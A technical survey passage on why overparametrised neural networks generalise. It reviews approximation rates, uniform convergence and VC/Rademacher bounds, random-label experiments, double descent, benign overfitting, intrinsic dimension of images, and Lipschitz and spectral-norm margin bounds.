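Jiao and colleagues review a proof that no method, neural or otherwise, can guarantee a faster rate over this whole class. With r = 2, halving the excess risk takes about 11 times as many examples when there are ten inputs, and 67 million times as many when there are a hundred.

For Barron's functions, the same trade-off gives a much better bound. With m neurons, the bound on the excess risk is a constant times C²/m + (md/n)·log n. In *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, Barron chooses m to balance the two terms and gets a bound of order C·√((d/n)·log n). Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of examples halves this bound for any d, provided that C stays the same. But the balance requires a fairly small network. With a hundred inputs, C = 10 and a million examples, the formula gives about 270 neurons and 27,000 weights, far fewer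 than the number of examples, so this kind of guarantee does not explain why an overparametrised network would predict well.

Johannes Schmidt-Hieber's *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (2020) bounds the excess risk for composite targets, which are built by composing simpler functions. If each of these functions has smoothness r of at least 1 and takes at most t inputs, the excess risk falls as n^(−2r/(2r + t)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. With r = 2 and t = 2, halving the excess risk takes about 2.8 times as many examples, however many inputs the whole function has. Schmidt-Hieber controls capacity by limiting the number of nonzero weights and their size. The network can have more weights than there are examples, but most of them must be zero. The bound also assumes that training comes close to the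 lowest training error possible within these limits, and the paper doesn't show that gradient descent would achieve this.

*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks Trained by (Stochastic) Gradient* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption for a single, fully connected deep network with smooth activation functions. After a suitable number of gradient descent steps, the network's excess risk is of order n^(−2β/(2β + γ)), up to logarithmic factors. β measures how well the target suits a particular kernel, which is a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures the capacity of the functions that the kernel generates. No method can guarantee a better rate under these conditions. The proof shows that a wide enough network's predictions stay close to those of gradient descent with the fixed kernel, so the known guarantee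 for kernels also applies to the network.

This is real progress on the optimisation error, but it offers little support for the argument about depth, because a fixed kernel does not learn the parts of a composite function from the data. The required width also grows quickly with the number of examples n. For β = ½ and γ = 1 it grows as n^(5/2), so 10,000 examples require about 10¹⁰ neurons in each layer, before counting constants and a factor of d. Although d does not appear explicitly in the rate, the general limit still applies to arbitrary smooth targets, so for them β and γ must take values that make the rate depend on d.

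### Compact functions that gradient descent cannot find

A function that a small network can represent may still be practically impossible to learn by gradient descent. One example is the product of an unknown subset of d inputs, each randomly +1 or −1. This is the kind of composite target that favours depth, since a tree of two-input parts can multiply the selected inputs and skip the others. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed that the gradient contains almost no information about which inputs are in the subset.

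With squared error, the target f affects the gradient for each weight only through the average of f(x) times the slope of the network's output with respect to that weight. There are 2ᵈ possible selections, and their products are uncorrelated, so the squares of these averages, summed over all 2ᵈ targets, cannot exceed the mean square of the slope. For a typical target, the part of the gradient that depends on f is therefore at most about 2^(−d/2) times the typical slope. With a hundred inputs that is about 10⁻¹⁵, which rounding errors or the noise from any feasible number of examples would hide. The examples do contain enough information, because ordinary elimination, which treats each example as a linear equation, usually finds the selection from little more than d of them.

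Barron recognised a similar gap in 1993. Adding neurons one at a time preserves the approximation rate and simplifies the search for weights, but Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate networks for the whole class in time polynomial in d. *Approximation is expensive* cites Hanin and Rolnick (2019), who found that random ReLU networks have far fewer straight pieces on average than their size allows, and so far fewer than Telgarsky's sawtooth. The extra capacity that depth provides in Telgarsky's example may therefore matter little in ordinary training.

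Composite structure is an assumption about the target. Without a limit on the number of parts, it excludes nothing, because any function of d bits can be built from two-input logic gates. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most such functions need on the order of 2ᵈ/d gates, so the assumption helps only if the number of parts is small. The success of deep networks on images does not prove that their targets have this structure, because other kinds of structure could produce the same success. Jiao and colleagues describe one alternative, in which the inputs lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible inputs. If images lay on a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent for r = 2 would contain 10 instead of 3,072, even if the target had no useful parts.

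Even if the target does have few parts, the theorem of Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues assumes a network already built with the right tree. A fully connected network can represent that tree and every other way of combining the inputs, so training has to find the right one from the examples.

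## Does limited capacity explain generalisation?

A fully connected network can combine its inputs in a huge number of ways, and many of them fit the training examples but predict new ones badly. Classical learning theory deals with this by limiting capacity, the number of different labellings of a dataset that a family of functions can fit. If a family is too limited to fit arbitrary labels but one of its functions fits a large training set, the fit is unlikely to be luck, so that function will probably do well on new data too. Overparametrised networks can fit arbitrary labels, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

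### One bound for every function in a family

If we choose a function before seeing the data, its training error works like an opinion poll. With 10,000 examples, it typically differs from the true risk by half a percentage point or less. But training chooses a function because it does well on these particular examples. If 1,024 functions assign yes-or-no labels at random, on average one of them will label all ten training examples correctly, and it will still be wrong on about half of new ones.

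Uniform convergence avoids this problem with a bound that covers every function in the family H at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

|R(f) − S(f)| ≤ ε for every f in H

so the bound holds whichever function training selects. For problems with two classes, the usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, which takes its name from Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a family has uniform convergence if and only if its capacity is finite.

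Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, give a version with constants. For a family of VC dimension V and n training examples, the expected size of the largest gap is at most

4√(V·log(n + 1)/n)

A linear classifier with ten features has a VC dimension of at most 11, so with a million examples the expected gap between training and test error is below five percentage points. With 50,000 examples, the bound exceeds 100% once the VC dimension passes about 290, which makes it vacuous because no error rate can be higher than 100%.

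Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the actual training inputs. It gives each input a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, finds the function in the family that matches these labels best, and averages over many random labellings:

Rad(H) = E[max over f in H of (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ))/n]

If the functions also output +1 or −1, Rad(H) is 1 for a family that can fit every labelling and close to 0 for one that can do little better than chance. With high probability, the true risk exceeds the training error by at most Rad(H) plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

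### Networks that fit random labels

In an experiment that closely resembles this definition, Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks with unchanged settings. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. When trained on the true labels without weight decay or altered images, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but it scored 85.75% on the test set. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning.

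They also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The network still fitted every training set perfectly, but its test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels increased. It therefore learned from the remaining true labels and memorised the random ones.

These results suggest that the Rademacher complexity of such networks is close to 1, which makes the bound useless. Because the complexity depends on the images but not on their labels, the bound is no better for the true labels. Bounds based on VC dimension have a similar problem, because they must hold for every source of data, including one with random labels, where the gap was about 90 percentage points. They therefore cannot guarantee a smaller gap for properly labelled photographs, where it was about 14. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one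 training example can change the result and also does not depend on the labels.

The bounds are still correct, because the family really does contain functions that fit the training images and fail on new ones.

### Unavoidable errors in the labels

Label noise limits these bounds further. When 10% of labels are unavoidably wrong, even the best interpolating network has a gap of at least ten percentage points, so any valid uniform bound for a family containing that network must be at least that large, however much data there is.

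Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, prove a stronger result for linear regression with more features than examples. Under squared error, no predictor's true risk can be below the variance of the noise, σ². In favourable conditions, the true risk of the interpolating solution with the smallest weight norm comes arbitrarily close to σ² as the data grow. But a uniform bound that covers the solutions from more than two-thirds of possible training sets cannot converge to a value of 1.5σ² or less. A theory of interpolation in noisy problems therefore has to explain why the true risk is close to the best possible, since the gap between training error and true risk will not be small.

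### Counting only the functions that training reaches

Limited capacity might still explain generalisation if we count only the functions that training returns on real data. After 2017, many researchers tried this approach, using bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested several of these bounds on five-layer networks that classified handwritten digits. When they quadrupled the training set, test error fell by about 45%, but two prominent bounds grew to about 2.5 times their previous value. With more examples, the weights moved further from their starting point, and the bounds increased with that distance. This problem was smaller when each training step used more examples.

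Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any uniform bound could work, and constructed the tightest one possible. They discarded a small share of unlikely training sets and kept only the functions that training returns on the others. The bound is the largest difference between the true risk of any of these functions and that function's error on any of the remaining training sets.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, and its label y is +1 or −1. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part z is random, with a squared length of about 32, and has nothing to do with the label. Starting from zero, one gradient step of size 1 for each example gives the weights

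w₁ = 2nu for the signal, and w₂ = y₁z₁ + … + yₙzₙ for the noise

The classifier is correct when its output multiplied by the right label is positive. The signal always contributes 4 to this product. On a new input, the noise contributes a random amount around zero. If D is 1,024 times n, this amount has a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier is wrong on about 3 new inputs in 100,000. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 because w₂ contains that example's own noise, so the product is about 36.

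Now suppose we reverse the noise in every training example and leave the signal and label alone. The signal still contributes 4, but the noise contributes −32, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is just as likely as the original. Even if the bound discards a quarter of all training sets, at least half of all training sets remain along with their reversed versions. The bound must then cover a classifier whose true risk is close to zero but whose error is 100% on a training set that the bound hasn't discarded, so the bound is close to 100%.

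The same thing happened in a network that Nagarajan and Kolter trained in the ordinary way. It had 100,000 hidden neurons and learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points, even when it had been trained on about 60,000 points.

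One weakness of the argument is that the classifier's error on the reversed data is much higher than its true risk, whereas people worry about the true risk being higher than the training error. The argument would not apply to a bound on the second difference alone. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but they know of no simple way to make existing methods one-sided. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

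Negrea and colleagues reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the trained function T with a substitute Q that is easier to analyse:

R(T) − S(T) = [R(T) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − S(Q)] + [S(Q) − S(T)]

In the linear example, Q can simply be the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has only a few weights, so uniform convergence bounds the middle bracket, and direct calculation shows that the first bracket is tiny. For noisy linear regression, Negrea and colleagues let Q be the minimum-norm fit to the same training examples without the noise in their labels. Uniform convergence can therefore still serve as one step in a proof. But limiting capacity does not show that the complicated part of the trained function adds little error on new inputs, so the first bracket needs a separate argument.

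### Double descent

In the classical account, test error first falls as a model grows, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that test error often peaks near the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and falls again in larger models. They called this pattern double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back to at least 1989.

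Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose that there are n examples and p independent, normally distributed features of equal variance. If p is larger than n, we take the fitting solution with the smallest weight norm, which gradient descent finds here if it starts from zero. Label noise of variance σ² then raises the expected true risk by

σ²p/(n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) if p > n + 1

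With 100 examples, this error is about σ² for 50 features, 10σ² for 90, 11σ² for 110, σ² for 200 and 0.1σ² for 1,000. Near the threshold, there is little choice of solution, and reproducing the noise takes large weights. With many more features, small weights are enough. The formula leaves out another error, which arises because the minimum-norm solution also shrinks the true signal. If the extra features are irrelevant, this loss grows with their number. Additional features therefore help only when the data suit a preference for small weights.

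In 2020 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in modern networks, including some trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels wrong. Nakkiran's group used a measure called effective model complexity, which Lafon and Thomas describe as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Test error peaks when this number is close to the number of training examples. Because the measure depends on the whole training procedure, training longer or weakening weight decay can take a network past the peak, just as adding neurons can.

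A network's size still affects whether longer training helps. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest learned mainly the correct labels during its first 100 passes through the data. It then began to fit the wrong ones, and its test loss rose until about the 7,000th pass, then fell again. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the wrong labels equally well, but their test loss did not fall a second time within a million passes, so fitting the wrong labels is not enough to produce the later improvement.

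### What counts as a more complex model

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that several of Belkin's examples show double descent only because the horizontal axis combines two kinds of growth. In an experiment with decision trees, Belkin and colleagues grew a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. When Curth and colleagues varied the size and number of trees separately, larger trees eventually made predictions worse or stopped improving them, while more trees never made them worse. The peak appeared exactly where the experiment switched from growing one tree to adding more, and switching earlier could move or remove it.

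In the linear models in Belkin's experiments, the effect of adding features also changes, though less obviously. Beyond n features, the minimum-norm solution still fits only n independent combinations of features, and extra features improve the choice of combinations. Curth and colleagues separated the number of combinations from the quality of that choice, and could then produce several peaks in test error, or a peak in a model that never fits its training data exactly.

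They propose a better count of parameters for methods whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels:

f(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ

The effective number of parameters is n times the average of s₁² + … + sₙ² over a chosen set of inputs. For a method that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples, this is n/k, or 2,000 for 10,000 examples and k = 5. An interpolating linear model reproduces each training label, so its count on the training inputs is n, however many features it has. On new inputs, the count falls as the model grows past the threshold. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the count on new inputs, the second descent disappeared, leaving the classical U-shape.

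This is good evidence that the raw number of weights is a poor measure of complexity. It is weaker evidence that complexity explains the error, because σ²(s₁² + … + sₙ²) is also the variance that label noise adds to a prediction when the s values do not depend on the labels. The count therefore includes part of the error it is meant to explain. Curth and colleagues did not study neural networks, and they left double descent in deep networks as an open question.

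### When fitting noise is harmless

In 2020 Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when minimum-norm linear regression can fit noisy labels and still predict almost as well as possible, which they called benign overfitting. The answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be these variances. As Negrea and colleagues restate the conditions, let

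rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)²/(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

and let k be the smallest number for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k/n and n/Rₖ all shrink to zero as n grows. Roughly, a few strong directions must carry the signal, and a far larger number of weak directions must absorb the noise.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and a million directions with variance 0.00001. Then k = 10, and the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001. The model learns the signal from the ten strong directions. It fits the noise through tiny adjustments along the million weak ones, which mostly cancel out on a new input. With only 2,000 weak directions, n/Rₖ would be 0.5, and fitting the noise would add much more error on new inputs.

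These conditions are easiest to meet when the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) studies growing numbers of examples from a fixed source of data, and adds an intermediate category. Its theory covers kernel regression, which predicts from the similarities between a new input and the training examples. Each eigenvalue of a kernel measures how readily the kernel uses one basic pattern, and the outcome depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. The table covers kernel regression without a ridge penalty (a form of weight decay), with other methods for comparison.

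| Type of fit | What the true risk approaches | Size of the i-th eigenvalue | Other methods with this behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible level | 1/(i·log² i) | Networks whose training stops early |
| Tempered | A fixed level above the lowest | i^(−α), with α > 1 | Interpolating networks, copying the nearest example |
| Catastrophic | Infinity or, in classification, random guessing | i^(−log i) or faster decay | Linear regression with as many features as examples |

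In the tempered case, the mean squared error approaches ασ², where σ² is the noise variance. For the common Laplace kernel, α is 1 + 1/d for d-dimensional inputs, so in ten dimensions fitting the noise adds only a tenth of the noise variance to the error. The more sharply selective Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically, but any fixed positive ridge penalty makes its overfitting benign. The derivation uses a non-rigorous approximation from statistical physics, though experiments agreed with it closely.

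All these kernels can fit any labels, so their capacity cannot explain why some generalise and others don't. The difference comes from which patterns each kernel is biased towards.

Mallinar and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They trained large image networks to distinguish animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels, then tested them on correctly labelled images, where an ideal network could have an error near zero. As the training set grew, the error instead levelled off at a value that increased with the share of flipped labels. In a similar test on photographs of house numbers, the error did approach zero when they stopped training early. The datasets were of moderate size, but the results suggest that "benign" is too generous for most interpolating networks. Kubo and colleagues call their largest network benign, but they tested only one size of training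 set, so their result could equally be tempered.

### The same effects in polynomials and Gaussian processes

None of this behaviour is peculiar to neural networks. Wilson reproduces much of it with a polynomial of degree 150, trained to minimise its error on the data plus a penalty

γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. Higher powers cost more, so the polynomial uses them only if the data require it. It gave reasonable fits to both simple and complicated patterns, yet it could also fit pure noise perfectly.

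In the universal approximation example, both the straight line and the fourth-degree polynomial with a spike at 0.5 fit the four training points on y = x exactly. With γ = 2, the penalty is 2 for the line and about 98,000 for the spiked polynomial, so the fitted model is the line. If the labels were random, no straight line would fit them, and fitting them would incur a larger penalty. Wilson also compared polynomials of degree 2 and 15 on three problems with training sets of various sizes. In every case, a degree-15 polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both unpenalised versions.

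Wilson makes a closer comparison with Zhang's experiment using a Gaussian process, a method that places probabilities directly on functions and can be as flexible as an infinitely wide network. When fitted to CIFAR-10 with some labels altered, the Gaussian process had no training error, and its test accuracy fell gradually as the share of altered labels rose. Wilson also shows double descent in a plain linear model.

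Wilson concludes from this that deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, since older theories already allow a very flexible model to prefer simple functions, and some of their bounds remain useful for large networks. The demonstrations show that a model can have enormous capacity and still predict well, but they tell us less about why networks do so. Wilson built the polynomial's preference for simple functions into its penalty. Zhang's Inception network reached 85.75% test accuracy without any such penalty, so its preference must come from somewhere else.

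### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Sometimes fitting the exceptions is part of the task. A language model should learn that English past tenses usually end in "-ed" and also that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a simple version of this problem. A linear rule determines most of the training labels, and the remaining fraction ε are random "facts". The model has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the facts, although the training data doesn't mark which labels are random.

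A linear classifier cannot both learn a rule and memorise random labels well, because weights that follow the rule get about half the random labels wrong. Kernel regression can do both. When inputs have many independent coordinates, any two are almost perpendicular, and the kernel acts like the sum of two parts. The first, a linear part of strength a, learns the rule. The second, a spike of strength b, has an effect only when the model compares an input with itself, so it can store a training label without affecting predictions for other inputs.

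The spike also helps with the rule. On new inputs, the model predicts like a linear one with a ridge penalty of b plus whatever penalty λ the user adds. Farné and colleagues show that the best penalty is

λ = a(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − b

or zero if this is negative. When 10% of the labels are facts, the ideal spike is about 0.94 times as strong as the linear part. A kernel with this ratio needs no added penalty, so it recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as kernel regression can. With 2.2 examples per input coordinate, it gets 20.8% of new labels wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The kernel that corresponds to a very wide ReLU network with random, fixed hidden weights has a ratio of only about 0.36. It needs a positive penalty to learn the rule equally well, and then it forgets some of the facts. If the spike is too strong, the kernel recalls all the facts but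 learns the rule less well.

Perfect recall does worsen generalisation when there is plenty of data. Halving the error on new inputs takes about four times as many examples with these kernels, but only twice as many with the best possible method. Farné and colleagues do not know whether any network can match that rate and still remember the facts.

They also trained networks on real images to tell cats from dogs and to memorise random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. They then froze everything except each network's final layer and refitted that layer with different penalties. With random features in place of trained ones, the penalty that gave the best test accuracy on cats and dogs caused the model to mislabel many of the cars. Features from a trained two-layer network reduced this conflict. With features from a trained four-layer network, the final layer that was best on new cats and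 dogs still gave every car its assigned label. The theory covers only fixed features, so it does not explain how training produced features that serve both purposes.

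## Does smoothness of the learned function explain good predictions?

Wilson's penalty makes a polynomial avoid sharp spikes between its training points. Networks trained without a penalty may avoid them too, and on the smoothness explanation this is why they predict well. "Smooth" has several meanings, though. A function is continuous if its graph has no jumps. Its Lipschitz constant L measures how steep it can be, and is the smallest number for which

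|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all x and y

Bounds on higher derivatives limit how quickly the slope itself can change.

Every ReLU network is continuous, and because it consists of finitely many linear pieces, it has a finite Lipschitz constant. Its slope changes abruptly where the pieces meet, so it has no second derivative there. Networks that predict badly also have these properties. In the example with four training points on y = x, the Lipschitz constant is 1 for the plain network and 41 for the spiked network. Only the size of the constant could explain why one predicts better than the other.

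Extra derivatives do not help unless something limits their size. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with two networks that have derivatives of every order. The first is any such network F(w, x) with weights w. The second is

G(w, x) = F(w, x) + ψ(x)·φ(w)

where ψ is a smooth bump that is zero at every training input but not at some test input, and φ has different values at the start and end of training. At the training inputs, the two networks have the same outputs and the same gradients, so gradient descent takes exactly the same steps with both. Yet during training their outputs at the test input change by different amounts. Predicting what happens there requires an assumption about how sharply the network can bend between examples.

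### The distance to the nearest training example

A limit on steepness gives a simple guarantee. Suppose that the target t has Lipschitz constant A, the network f has Lipschitz constant B, and the two agree at every training input. If x is a new input and z is the nearest training input, then

|f(x) − t(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(z)| + |t(z) − t(x)| ≤ (A + B)·|x − z|

At x = 0.5 in the four-point example, the nearest training input is 0.5 away, so the error is at most 1 for the plain network and 21 for the spiked one. The actual errors are 0 and 10. The argument applies to a single trained network, however many weights it has. But it also requires the target function to be smooth, and noise in the training labels raises the bound.

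Jin, Lu and colleagues (2019) proved a version for classification in *Quantifying the generalization error in deep learning*. It combines the smoothness of the network with a measure of how well the training images cover their own class without overlapping the others. After they adjusted for the number of classes, the test error of fully connected networks rose roughly linearly with a dataset's difficulty on this measure.

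The guarantee is useful only if new inputs have close neighbours in the training set. Placing training points at 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 along each axis puts every point of the unit cube within 0.05 of a training point in each coordinate. This grid takes 100 points in two dimensions and 10¹⁰ in ten. The straight-line distance to the nearest training point can be as large as 0.07 in two dimensions and 0.16 in ten, so if A and B are both 1, the guarantee only limits the error to 0.14 or 0.32. The growth in the number of points is another case of the curse of dimensionality, and it makes such a grid infeasible for images.

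Limiting capacity has the same problem. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) links the generalisation gap to Rademacher complexity, and Rademacher complexity to the largest Lipschitz constant in the family. But functions that take values between −1 and 1 with a Lipschitz constant of L can fit any labels on points at least 2/L apart, so their Rademacher complexity on such points is 1. With more than two inputs and densely packed examples, the complexity falls only as about L·n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs, so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many examples. Also bounding the target's second derivatives helps, but not enough, as the earlier calculation for a hundred inputs showed.

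### How many dimensions do images have?

The usual reply is that images lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of all pixel values, the structure that Jiao and colleagues describe. Random pixels almost never form a recognisable picture, but slightly changing a photograph's brightness or contrast produces another one. The dimension of the surface, called the intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent ways an image can vary.

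Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this dimension from the distances between neighbouring images. On a surface of dimension m, the number of images within distance r of a given image grows like rᵐ, so comparing the distances to its nearest few neighbours gives an estimate of m. The estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images they treated as lists of 150,528 numbers. The ranges reflect how many neighbours they used. They checked the method on artificial images from a generator with ten adjustable inputs, and the estimates settled around ten.

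Pope and colleagues then trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in artificial images. When the generator had more adjustable inputs, the networks needed more examples to reach the same test error. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, which adds pixels but no new variation, made almost no difference. This is good evidence that intrinsic dimension affects learning, because the experiment varied it directly. The pattern in real datasets was less regular, and they conclude that other features of the data matter too.

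Later estimates vary widely. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Close to the surface, the model's corrections point straight back towards it, so the number of independent directions among them is the number of dimensions the surface lacks. Subtracting this from the number of pixels gives the surface's dimension. The method gave 11 for a 10-dimensional sphere and 51 for a 50-dimensional one. According to *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025), it gives 66 for the digit 1 in MNIST and 152 for the digit 9, and later work found that the neighbour method severely underestimates the dimension.

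*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight methods on images of the digit 1 and got estimates from about 8 to 85, most of them below 16. The method that gave 85 also gave 26 for photographs of a sculpted face that vary in only three ways (two camera angles and the lighting), so the highest estimates are not necessarily the most accurate. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found that diffusion-based estimates for natural images also depend on the architecture of the diffusion model, although they still rank images sensibly from simple to complex. Real data may not even have a single intrinsic dimension, since *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports that it may not obey one bound on dimension throughout.

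Even with the low estimates of dimension, CIFAR-10 has too few images for the nearest-point argument to work. If the images filled a 13-dimensional unit cube, the grid above would need 10¹³ of them, and in 26 dimensions it would need 10²⁶, but the training set has only 50,000. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image, comparing pixel by pixel, gets well under half of the test images right, far fewer than Zhang's Inception network did without regularisation. The network must be using regularities that pixel-by-pixel distance between images does not capture.

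### Layer norms and margins

Another approach is to estimate smoothness from the weights. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms.

To turn this into a guarantee for classification, we also need the margin, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. If the margin is γ and the Lipschitz constant is L, the input must move by at least γ/(√2·L) before the answer changes. Neither number means much alone, because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes both L and every margin ten times larger without changing any answer. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives this kind of rescaling as the reason a valid bound has to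 use their ratio.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is at most the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus a term of order

|X|·P·log(W)/(γn) + √(log(1/δ)/n)

up to further logarithmic factors. |X| is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the n training inputs, and W is the width of the widest layer. For a ReLU network with k layers,

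P = s₁s₂…sₖ·[(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (bₖ/sₖ)^(2/3)]^(3/2)

where sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i and bᵢ adds up the lengths of its neurons' weight vectors. The number of weights does not appear directly.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea on AlexNet, an early deep image network, by training it on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The product of the spectral norms was higher with random labels, where the generalisation gap was also larger. The product kept rising after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The measure therefore depends on the labels, unlike VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. It is less good at distinguishing hard problems from those where there is nothing to learn. By this measure, CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, appeared about as difficult with its correct labels as CIFAR-10 did with random ones. Bartlett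 and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100, but a network can learn something about new images from correct labels and nothing from random ones.

The bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee. In a network with ten layers of 512 neurons whose weights only rotate their inputs, every s is 1 and every b is 512. With 50,000 inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, |X|·P/(γn) is about 72 before constants and logarithms. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, even though the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. It is also one of the bounds that grew with the training set in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment while test error fell.

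The product of spectral norms can be far higher than the network's steepest slope, because different layers may stretch different inputs. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product is 100, but the two layers together leave positive inputs unchanged. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the gap in ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet. The product was about 40 orders of magnitude higher than the steepest slope they found at any of 200,000 images.

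The true constant lies between these values, and no known method computes it efficiently for every network. Khromov and Singh argue that it is much closer to the lower one on realistic inputs. When they measured a smaller network's slopes at mixtures of the 1,000 images where it was steepest, typical slopes did not double. For a classifier with only two inputs, they could check a million points across the whole input region. The steepest slope was 144, compared with 136 at the training points and 389 for the product. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), on smoothness in heavily compressed language models, also calls the product a significantly loose bound.

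### Measured sensitivity and test error

Slopes measured at real images are more informative. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of fully connected networks and measured how much small random changes to test images altered the class probabilities. Among 2,160 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, those with lower average sensitivity to these changes tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. The same was true on three other image datasets.

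They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. Correct labels, altered copies of the training images, ReLUs and training on small batches each reduced both the gap and the sensitivity. These comparisons do not show that lower sensitivity causes the smaller gap, because each setting could affect the two separately.

Low sensitivity is hard to interpret because it partly reflects confidence. When a network assigns nearly all its probability to one class, small changes to the image barely affect the probabilities. Novak and colleagues found that sensitivity was less predictive when they measured it on the raw outputs from which the network calculates its probabilities. The images with the highest sensitivities were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had sensitivities many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

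Khromov and Singh connected smoothness with double descent. They trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 and found that the steepest measured slope rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell, much as test loss did. This is also a correlation, though it is what one would expect if larger networks fit the same data more smoothly. Jin and colleagues had instead found that smoothness decreases as networks get deeper and wider. They estimated smoothness from the product of spectral norms, which can grow very quickly with depth, and this may explain part of the difference.

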